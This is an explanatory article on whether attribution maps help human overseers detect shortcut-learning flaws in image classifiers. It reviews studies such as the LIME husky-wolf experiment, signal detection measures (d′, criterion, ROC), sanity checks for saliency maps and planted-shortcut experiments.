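# Do human overseers detect model flaws when shown attribution maps?

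## Attribution maps, shortcuts and the case for showing maps to overseers

An attribution map, which many researchers call a saliency map, is a heatmap over a machine-learning model's input. It shows an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. On a photograph or an X-ray, the regions that contributed most usually appear as bright patches. Researchers have proposed that people who look at these maps might notice flaws in a model even when its measured accuracy is high.

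That person is an overseer, someone who must judge whether to rely on a model or on one of its outputs. A hospital official who decides whether to install an X-ray classifier is an overseer, and so is the radiologist who reads the classifier's output for one patient. Whether maps help overseers depends on the overseers as well as the maps, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which people use the maps.

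### Image classifiers and shortcuts

An image classifier gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list and outputs the class with the highest score. Most classifiers of the past decade are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the network ends up using. Developers test the network on images they held back from training, and these usually come from the same collection as the training images.

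A classifier can pass that check for a bad reason. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes swapped places it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape. Held-back pictures from the same source could not have exposed this, since location and shape give the same answers on them. The same thing happens with photographs, where a network that recognises cows on grass may fail to recognise a cow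 on a beach.

Medical images give models many chances to learn shortcuts. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so an image's source was a strong clue to its label. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-back images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When it was tested on each of the two hospitals separately, so that the source could not help, it scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

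A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

The scanner can serve as a shortcut, just as the token can. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that a network could identify the scanner model from a hip X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. Their fracture detector had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images, but only 0.52, no better than chance, when they balanced the test set so that patient traits and hospital variables, including the scanner, no longer predicted a fracture. Another team's fracture detector kept its AUC of 0.99 on a test set balanced in a similar way, though for fewer variables. An overseer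 may therefore see both sound and flawed models, and has to tell them apart.

### How the maps are made

Gradient methods measure how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and drew its size as brightness. The bright pixels are those that need to change least to move the score most. The resulting maps look speckled, so Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averaged the maps from some 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. They had no ground truth for the maps, so they judged them partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. That standard suits oversight badly, because an accurate map will fail it if the classifier uses the background.

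A derivative can also miss a feature that matters. Take a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the curve is flat and the derivative is zero, although the input is responsible for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate Integrated Gradients. Their method starts from a baseline x′, for images usually a black picture, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

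attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 in the input gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. Several proofs show that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the path in advance.

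Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, each showing roughly where some visual pattern occurs in the image. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it over all positions to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. The result is a coarse map, 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks, which looks like a blurry blob when stretched over the image. The maps distinguish well between classes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat.

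Perturbation methods change a model's input and measure how its output changes, without using the model's internals. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original, and displays the patches with the largest positive coefficients. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Computing Shapley values exactly means switching features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order. An image has too many possible orders to compute this average exactly,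 so SHAP approximates it.

Two of these methods can give different attributions for the same model even when neither contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

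### Why show maps to people at all

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that people have knowledge of the subject that accuracy figures don't capture. Suppose a patient's ID number correlates with the diagnosis in both the training and the test data. The model's predictions would look excellent, and the error would be very hard to find from the raw data. An explanation that listed "patient ID" among the reasons for a prediction would make the error obvious to anyone.

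Their real example was a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on new web pages about religion. A version trained on cleaned-up posts scored 88.6% on the original test but 69.0% on the web pages. The researchers then showed online workers word-level explanations from both classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. The workers were good at picking the one trained on cleaned-up posts with every kind of explanation tested. However, no group chose without explanations. Workers comparing two models could also assume that one was worse, whereas an overseer with a single model does not know whether it is flawed.

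There is a stronger example from medicine. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of COVID-19 classifier that many teams had published early in the pandemic, trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. The networks lost half their predictive performance on images from other sources. Attribution maps often highlighted the left-right markers, arrows and edges of the image. When the researchers swapped markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

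They also warned that testing at a new hospital is not a complete safeguard, because some shortcuts, such as a patient's sex, can also work there. They concluded that explainable AI "should be seen as a prerequisite to clinical deployment". The maps were useful in this investigation, but unlike most overseers, the investigators who read them already had a failed outside test to explain and could edit images to check a suspicion.

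### The husky and the wolf

The best-known evidence that maps help people comes from a small experiment in the LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

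Twenty-seven graduate students took part, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky in snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten images with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

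Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier. Afterwards 3 did. The number who named snow rose from 12 to 25.

The rise in the second figure is large, and the explanations probably contributed to it. But the study had no control group, so it is unclear how much. Every student saw the same ten pictures and answered the same questions twice, always in the same order. A second look at a husky in snow labelled "wolf" might by itself have led some of them to the answer, particularly as the researchers had recruited people who knew what a spurious correlation was. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), who later ran their own husky-wolf experiment, add in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the study lacked a condition with an uninformative map.

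The fall in trust is even harder to interpret. All the students judged the same flawed classifier, so distrust was always the right answer. Suppose seven of them had also stopped trusting a sound classifier, one that used the animals' faces, after seeing its explanations. The husky result would then show that explanations make people warier in general without helping them tell good models from bad. The study did not include a sound classifier, so it could not measure how often explanations led students to distrust one. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) later included a model without defects in a study of this type.

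### What has to be true for a map to help

The case for showing maps to overseers is an argument with four premises:

1. The map carries evidence of the flaw.
2. The overseer notices that evidence.
3. The overseer reads it as a flaw.
4. The overseer therefore decides better than without the map.

A map may carry no usable evidence of a flaw that has no specific location in the image. LIME's inventors concede that patches cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the sepia is everywhere. The hospital signal that Zech and colleagues studied was nearly as spread out. In a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The team learned through manual review of the images that two departments of one hospital used different scanners, whose images differed in colour scheme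 and printed text.

A radiologist may overlook a highlight on the metal token because the token is small and in a corner, and radiologists focus on the lungs. Even an overseer who notices a highlight off the main object has to interpret it, and its location in the background is a poor guide to whether the model is flawed. An Integrated Gradients map of a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf under it, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider that reasonable because context can be real evidence about what an object is. An overseer could mistake snow under a wolf for the same kind of evidence.

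These losses multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a map revealed the flaw in 80% of flawed models, and that overseers noticed it in 80% of those cases and recognized it as a flaw in 80% of the cases they noticed. They would then catch about half of the flawed models this way. Whether that counts as a benefit depends on how many the same people would have caught without maps. In the husky study, 17 of the 27 students already did not trust the model when they had seen two wrong predictions but no explanations.

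A "flaw" can also be either a fault in the model as a whole or an error in a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between trusting a model, which means being confident that it will behave reasonably in use, and trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it. An overseer judging a model looks at a sample of cases, usually before deployment, and accepts or rejects the whole system. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer in this situation, who receives a model that detects knee arthritis by a hospital tag on the X-ray and has not been told about the tag. An overseer judging a prediction has one image, one output and perhaps a map, and must decide whether the output is wrong.

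Success at one task does not imply success at the other. The snow classifier was right about eight of the ten photographs, so a student who rejected every output because the model was bad would have been wrong eight times. Conversely, a well-regarded Google network labelled an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard, which both instruments have. Ribeiro and colleagues say that this explanation increases trust in the classifier, because the network had relied on a sensible feature. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but the label was still wrong, and a map highlighting the guitar would give an overseer little reason to question it.

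## What it means to detect a flaw: hits, false alarms and ROC curves

The husky study had no unflawed classifier for comparison. To measure whether people can tell flawed models from unflawed ones, an experiment must show them both kinds and score their answers for each kind separately. The standard method for this is signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals such as a quiet tone. It works the same way for detecting flawed models or wrong outputs.

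### Four outcomes and two numbers

An overseer who judges an item, whether a whole model or a single output, either flags it as flawed or passes it. The item itself is either flawed or sound, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer flags it | Overseer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | Hit | Miss |
| Sound item | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The name "correct rejection" can mislead. The overseer correctly rejects the idea that there is a flaw, which means accepting the item.

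The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the overseer flags. Neither rate means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything has a hit rate of 1.

Combining the two rates requires a model of how people decide. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes the simplest version. Each item gives the overseer some amount of evidence of a flaw, measured on a single scale. The evidence from sound items follows a bell curve, and the evidence from flawed items follows another of the same width, centred higher. The curves overlap because some sound items look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The overseer picks a cut-off and flags everything above it.

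Discriminability, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. An experimenter cannot see the curves but can calculate both numbers from H and F using a function called z. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

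d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

d′ is the distance between the centres of the sound and flawed curves, measured in standard deviations. If 20% of sound items lie above the cut-off, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. We can use the hit rate in the same way to find the cut-off's distance from the centre of the flawed curve, then combine the two distances to get d′.

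When d′ is 0, the overseer flags sound and flawed items at the same rate. A positive c means the overseer wants strong evidence before flagging an item, and a negative c means weak evidence is enough. When c is 0, the overseer misses flawed items at the same rate as they wrongly flag sound ones.

### A map that only makes people flag more

Suppose one group of overseers judges a set of models without attribution maps, and a similar group judges the same models with them. The numbers are invented.

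| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| z(H) | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.31 |
| d′ | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| c | 0.42 | −0.11 |

The overseers with maps catch 20 percentage points more of the flawed models, but their d′ is no higher because they also flag more of the sound ones. Overseers without maps could have reached almost the same rates if someone had told them to be more suspicious. If the maps had raised the hit rate to 0.70 while the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.20, d′ would have risen to 1.37.

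The practical effect depends on prevalence, the share of items that are flawed. Take 1,000 models of which 20, or 2%, are flawed. Without maps, the overseers flag 10 flawed models and 196 sound ones, so 4.9% of their flags are right, and 79% of all their judgements are correct. With maps they flag 14 flawed models and 372 sound ones. Now 3.6% of the flags are right, and accuracy is down to 62%. (This assumes that H and F stay the same when flaws are rare, though people tend to search differently for rare targets.)

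More flagging can still be worthwhile. In this example it catches four more flawed models at the price of about 176 more false alarms, which is a good trade if a missed flaw costs more than 44 times as much as a false alarm. Douer and Meyer give the general rule for the best cut-off. The overseer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

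β = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At 2% prevalence the first fraction is 49. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, β is 1 and the best criterion is neutral. If the two errors are equally bad, the overseer should demand very strong evidence before reporting a flaw. An instruction or different incentives could shift the criterion with less effort than a map.

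### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

Yes-or-no judgements give one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, H and F, at whatever criterion the overseer used. Confidence ratings give several pairs from the same judgements. Suppose overseers without maps rate 100 flawed and 100 sound models from 1 ("certainly sound") to 5 ("certainly flawed"). An experimenter can then calculate H and F as if the overseers had flagged only the 5s, then the 4s and 5s, and so on.

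| Rating | Flawed models | Sound models | H if flagging from this rating up | F if flagging from this rating up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 25 | 13 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 19 | 28 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 11 | 34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for each row, starting from the corner where both are 0. Flagging from 4 up matches the rates of the group without maps in the earlier example, and flagging from 3 up matches those of the group with maps. Both groups are therefore on the same curve, and the maps only moved people along it. A map that helped people discriminate would lift the curve towards the top left corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

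The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all the cut-offs in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed model has a higher rating than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.71, and the smooth curve for a d′ of 0.84 gives 0.72.

The AUC measures only discriminability, so it does not depend on prevalence or on how readily people flag. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, mention a study of sexist statements that mistakenly treated the AUC as a blend of sensitivity (their term for discriminability) and response bias. Because the AUC does not measure response bias, a good one does not show that overseers will choose a sensible cut-off when they have to accept or reject a model. The ratings also have to be spread out, because if nearly everyone answers 1 or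 5, the middle of the curve is mostly guesswork.

### Measures that mix the two effects

Many studies of explanations report neither d′ nor an ROC curve. Instead, they often ask people how much they trust the model. A fall in trust may only mean that people have become warier of any model. In the husky study, distrust of the bad classifier rose from 63% to 89% of the students. If distrust of a sound classifier would also have risen, from 30% to 64%, the group's d′ would have stayed about the same. Trust ratings are much more useful when people also rate sound models and the researchers keep the individual answers, because they can then treat those answers as confidence ratings and draw an ROC curve.

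Agreement with the model's outputs is no better as a measure of detection. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an overseer who rejects exactly those 20 and an overseer who rejects 20 correct outputs instead both agree with the model 98% of the time.

Accuracy takes account of which outputs are wrong, but it also depends on the prevalence of flaws. In the example, adding maps lowers accuracy from 79% to 62% when 2% of the models are flawed, raises it from 65% to 66% when half are flawed, and raises it from 56% to 68% when 80% are flawed. H and F, with and without maps, are the same at all three prevalences. Maps would therefore appear to have almost no effect in an experiment with equal numbers of flawed and sound models, and a large benefit in one with mostly flawed models. At 2% prevalence, an overseer who never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

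Median ratings also lose information about how well people tell flawed models from sound ones. Suppose the median suspicion rating is 4 for flawed models and 2 for sound ones. Discrimination would be perfect if every flawed model got a 4 and every sound one a 2. But the medians would be the same if 60% of flawed models got a 4 and the rest a 1, while 60% of sound models got a 2 and the rest a 5. The AUC would then be 0.36, which is worse than guessing. And if maps raise the median for flawed models from 3 to 4, people may just have become more suspicious of all models.

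### Credit only for the right flaw

An overseer can also flag a flawed model for the wrong reason. Suppose an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag, but the overseer rejects it because the map highlights a rib. Ordinary scoring counts this as a hit. Location-sensitive scoring counts a hit only if the overseer flags the model and identifies the actual flaw, by marking it on the image or naming the feature.

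Checking whether overseers name the right flaw can change the conclusion about whether a map helps. In the worked example, suppose overseers without maps catch 50 of 100 flawed models and name the right flaw in 20 of those. With maps, they catch 70. If they name the right flaw in 60 of those, the maps gave them useful information that d′ did not capture. If they still name it in only 20, the extra hits came from general suspicion.

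An experimenter can draw an ROC curve from these scores by plotting the share of flawed items that people both flag and locate against the ordinary false-alarm rate. The curve may not reach the top right corner, because someone who flags everything gets credit only for the flaws they locate. An area of 0.5 no longer means chance performance. The chance level depends on how many plausible places or features people could point to, so the experimenter has to calculate it for each task.

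The husky study came close to this kind of scoring, since it separately counted the students who distrusted the classifier and those who named snow. From these totals, between 2 and 12 of the 27 students must have done both before seeing the explanations, and at least 22 afterwards. The gain is clear, but the matching false-alarm rate is unknown.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored whether AI overseers rejected bad recommendations for the right reason. Five language models audited restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Rejecting a bad recommendation counted as a hit, and it was a "right-reason hit" if the overseer also named the broken requirement. Of all hits, 98.1% were right-reason hits, which rules out that the models were catching errors simply by rejecting many recommendations.

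### Oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a general framework for human oversight. Laws and ethical guidelines call for effective oversight in high-risk settings. Langer and colleagues take "effective" to mean that oversight reliably reduces the risks of using the system. They argue that this depends on overseers reliably detecting errors, so researchers should ask how features of the task, the system and the person affect how well people detect errors and how readily they report them.

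In the two online experiments of *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), participants checked information that an AI had extracted. The information they got beforehand and the way the interface presented the data during the task both significantly affected how well they detected errors.

The framework is easiest to apply to inaccurate outputs. If a classifier labels a healthy lung as pneumonia, a later diagnosis can confirm the error. Langer and colleagues also want to cover unfair outputs, which are harder because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can calculate an overseer's d′. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, 30 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified, and the model shortlists exactly those 50. An overseer flags the shortlist as unfair. The flag is a hit if fairness means equal selection rates for men and women, but a false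 alarm if it means selecting everyone who is qualified and nobody else.

People will often disagree about the choice. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note that the many definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. They ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it finds only one type of violation.

Jakob and colleagues show how an experiment can deal with this, although their participants judged a fictional company's managers rather than an AI. The participants first learned the standard from examples. An employee deserved a pay rise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5, and participants had to predict 18 of 20 consecutive decisions correctly before moving on. They then reviewed 256 decisions, each with the employee's name and portrait, and flagged those they suspected of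 bias. In the first study, which had 247 participants, 64 of the 256 decisions broke the standard.

Across the first three studies, harm had a large effect on response bias and only a small one on sensitivity. Participants were more willing to call a decision biased when it denied someone a rise than when it granted one. An overseer might likewise flag more of a model's outputs when the stakes are high without being much better at telling which are wrong.

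Regulation could have a similar effect. The European Union's AI Act says that overseers of high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this requirement may give companies an incentive to design systems whose overseers overcorrect. Such overseers would have a lower criterion, but their d′ might not change.

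### Hidden bias behind equal performance

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether the design of an AI aid could shift people's criterion while their performance stayed the same. The 290 participants, all in the UK, judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some sets included words that suggested a false theme. Each participant judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

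Benk and Miller randomly assigned the participants to five conditions. A control group had no AI. Three groups got recommendations that were right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

The control group was cautious about saying that a theme was present, with an estimated criterion c of 1.16. Compared with the control group, c was significantly lower with a recommendation alone (by 0.19), with a recommendation and an explanation (by 0.34), and with a recommendation and the exploration tool (by 0.21). The group without recommendations did not differ significantly from the control group. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between conditions, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed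 the shift in c. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

A hit in this experiment means spotting a theme, not catching an AI error, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations make overseers accept more wrong outputs. Benk and Miller's description of performance as "identical" across conditions, in their abstract, is also too strong, because a non-significant difference in d′ based on ten puzzles per phase doesn't rule out a real difference.

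In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, accuracy changed even though the AI overseers became no worse at discriminating. Some recommendations came with a written account of the checks behind them. When the customer reviews did not name their restaurant, the most elaborate account raised the false-alarm rate from 0.39 to 0.60 and cut accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70, compared with no account. The criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. The small rise in d′ means little, because the hit rate was already 0.99 and differences that close to 1 are hard to measure.

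*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets on people who received AI advice, in tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. For cases where a person initially disagreed with the AI, it counted following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. People followed the AI 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, and these overall rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.43. Four of the datasets included explanations, in 16 conditions, some of them with heatmaps. There was no clear overall pattern in either d′ or c when people got explanations.

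The sign of c needs care in comparisons like this because its meaning depends on what counts as a hit. A negative c means a readiness to accept advice in Berger and colleagues' analysis, but a readiness to reject it when a hit means catching a flaw.

### Objections and remedies

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves have equal widths. The curve for flawed models may be wider, since some flaws are glaring and others are nearly invisible. A change in criterion can then look like a change in discriminability. Suppose the flawed curve is centred one unit above the sound curve and is one and a half times as wide. Overseers with a false-alarm rate of 0.20 would appear to have a d′ of 0.95. If they became more suspicious and their false-alarm rate rose to 0.38, their apparent d′ would fall to 0.77, even though they saw the same evidence.

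The usual remedy is to collect confidence ratings and plot z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off. Bell curves of equal width give a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is below 1, the curve for flawed models is wider, and the AUC is a safer summary than d′.

Some researchers use measures that do not assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies two of them, A′ for sensitivity and B″D for bias, to systems that explain their recommendations. In the worked example, A′ is 0.74 both with and without maps, while B″D goes from 0.60 to −0.18, so the conclusion is the same. But A′ is calculated from a single pair of rates, so it too depends on an assumption about the rest of the ROC curve.

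Small numbers of flawed items are often a bigger problem. With ten flawed items per person, the difference between hit rates of 0.50 and 0.70 is two items, which could easily be luck. Someone who catches every flaw has a hit rate of 1, and because z(1) is infinite, d′ has no finite value. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, recommend the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, and does the same for false alarms and sound items. Four hits out of four then become 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. But 20 out of 20 become 0.98, so two people with perfect records can end up with different values of d′ just because one saw more items. Peh and colleagues therefore advise estimating sensitivity across several tests.

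Pooling everyone's answers into one hit rate and one false-alarm rate bases each rate on more data, but it can hide how well individuals discriminate. If two overseers both have a d′ of 2, but one is very cautious (c = 1) and the other very suspicious (c = −1), their pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.28. A multilevel model avoids this by estimating d′ and c for each person while using the whole group's data to make the estimates more stable. It can also allow for some items being harder than others, which radiologists have long had to deal with in their studies.

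When people judge whole models, a study may collect only one judgement from each person, and even a multilevel model cannot estimate an individual's d′ from that. Researchers can then only compare a group that judged a flawed model with a group that judged a sound one, which takes many people. If 17 out of 27 participants reject a flawed model, the hit rate is 63%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 78%, and the false-alarm rate from the other group adds further uncertainty to d′.

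## Whether the map carries evidence of the flaw

Researchers can test the first premise without human participants by building flawed and sound models, computing attribution maps for both and measuring how the maps differ. If the maps are the same, an overseer can't use them to tell the models apart, however careful or expert the overseer is.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A flawed and a sound classifier may share the same architecture and differ only in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a method's maps don't depend on the parameters, they will be identical for both classifiers. An overseer who relies only on the map then can't tell the two apart and will have a d′ of 0.

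In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They also compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the true labels. In both cases a useful map should change a great deal.

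Randomizing the model's parameters changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, but Guided Backprop maps stayed the same even when all the parameters were random. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. With Integrated Gradients, randomizing the top layers scrambled which pixels counted for the class and which against it, but the outline of a bird remained visible even as more layers were randomized. An overseer who sees only how bright each pixel is could mistake such a map for a sensible one.

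Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method that fails this check cannot help anyone debug a model, because debugging depends on what the model has learned. That is right if the maps never change, but later work shows that whether a method passes depends on how researchers run the check. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated it on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Five of eight methods failed on a collapsed-lung dataset and two of eight failed on a pneumonia dataset, but Guided Backprop passed on both. It also passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label.

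Part of the problem is that many of these studies compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how closely matching patches of two images agree in brightness, contrast and pattern. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no structure in common. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, among maps that are not negatively correlated, the expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, as random noise is. A noisy method can therefore pass the randomization check because its maps never resemble each other. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backprop did worse than the plain gradient on this check but better at picking out regions that changed the model's output when blurred.

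*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes passing the check as necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the model and still be useless for the task.

### Planting a flaw and looking for it in the maps

Four years after the first check, Adebayo and colleagues directly tested whether maps reveal a shortcut. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the training images of the pre-puberty group, so that a network could recognise that group by the tag alone. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

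A network may not use a shortcut, so the researchers measured each model's reliance on it with a spurious score. They added the tag to untagged images that the model had not assigned to the pre-puberty group. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to that group. They called a model flawed if it scored above 0.85, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and every class.

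Next they compared maps using SSIM. The table gives the range of average scores for the hospital tag across the three tasks. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Measure | Maps compared | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal | Flawed model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Cause-for-concern | Flawed and sound model, both on an untagged image | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
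| False-alarm | Flawed and sound model, both on a tagged image | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| False-alarm against the ideal map | Sound model on a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

A high known-signal score is good because it means the flawed model's map shows the tag. The other three scores should be low. A high cause-for-concern score means the flawed model's maps look normal when the tag is absent, and high false-alarm scores mean a sound model's maps look like a flawed model's when the tag is present. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

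The known-signal scores are evidence of the flaw only where they exceed the scores in the last row. On hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients scored much higher for the flawed models (0.67) than for the sound ones (0.46). On dog photographs, the sound models' plain gradient maps matched the "tag only" picture slightly better than the flawed models' maps did (0.76 versus 0.71). In that setting, an overseer who rejected every model whose map highlighted the tag would catch many flawed models but wrongly reject about as many sound ones.

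Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on none of the images in the third. Networks trained under the first condition used the watermark, since their average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it no longer predicted the animal.

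The maps hardly reflected this. For each of five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, the researchers measured the attribution in the watermark's area relative to the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this measure, while the network's training explained at most 3%. Even networks that had never seen a watermark in training produced maps that highlighted it, and the maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. The result may not hold for every kind of map, since Clark and colleagues ignored the sign of the attributions and did not test Grad-CAM. Their watermark was also an imperfect shortcut, so the networks still benefited from using the animal.

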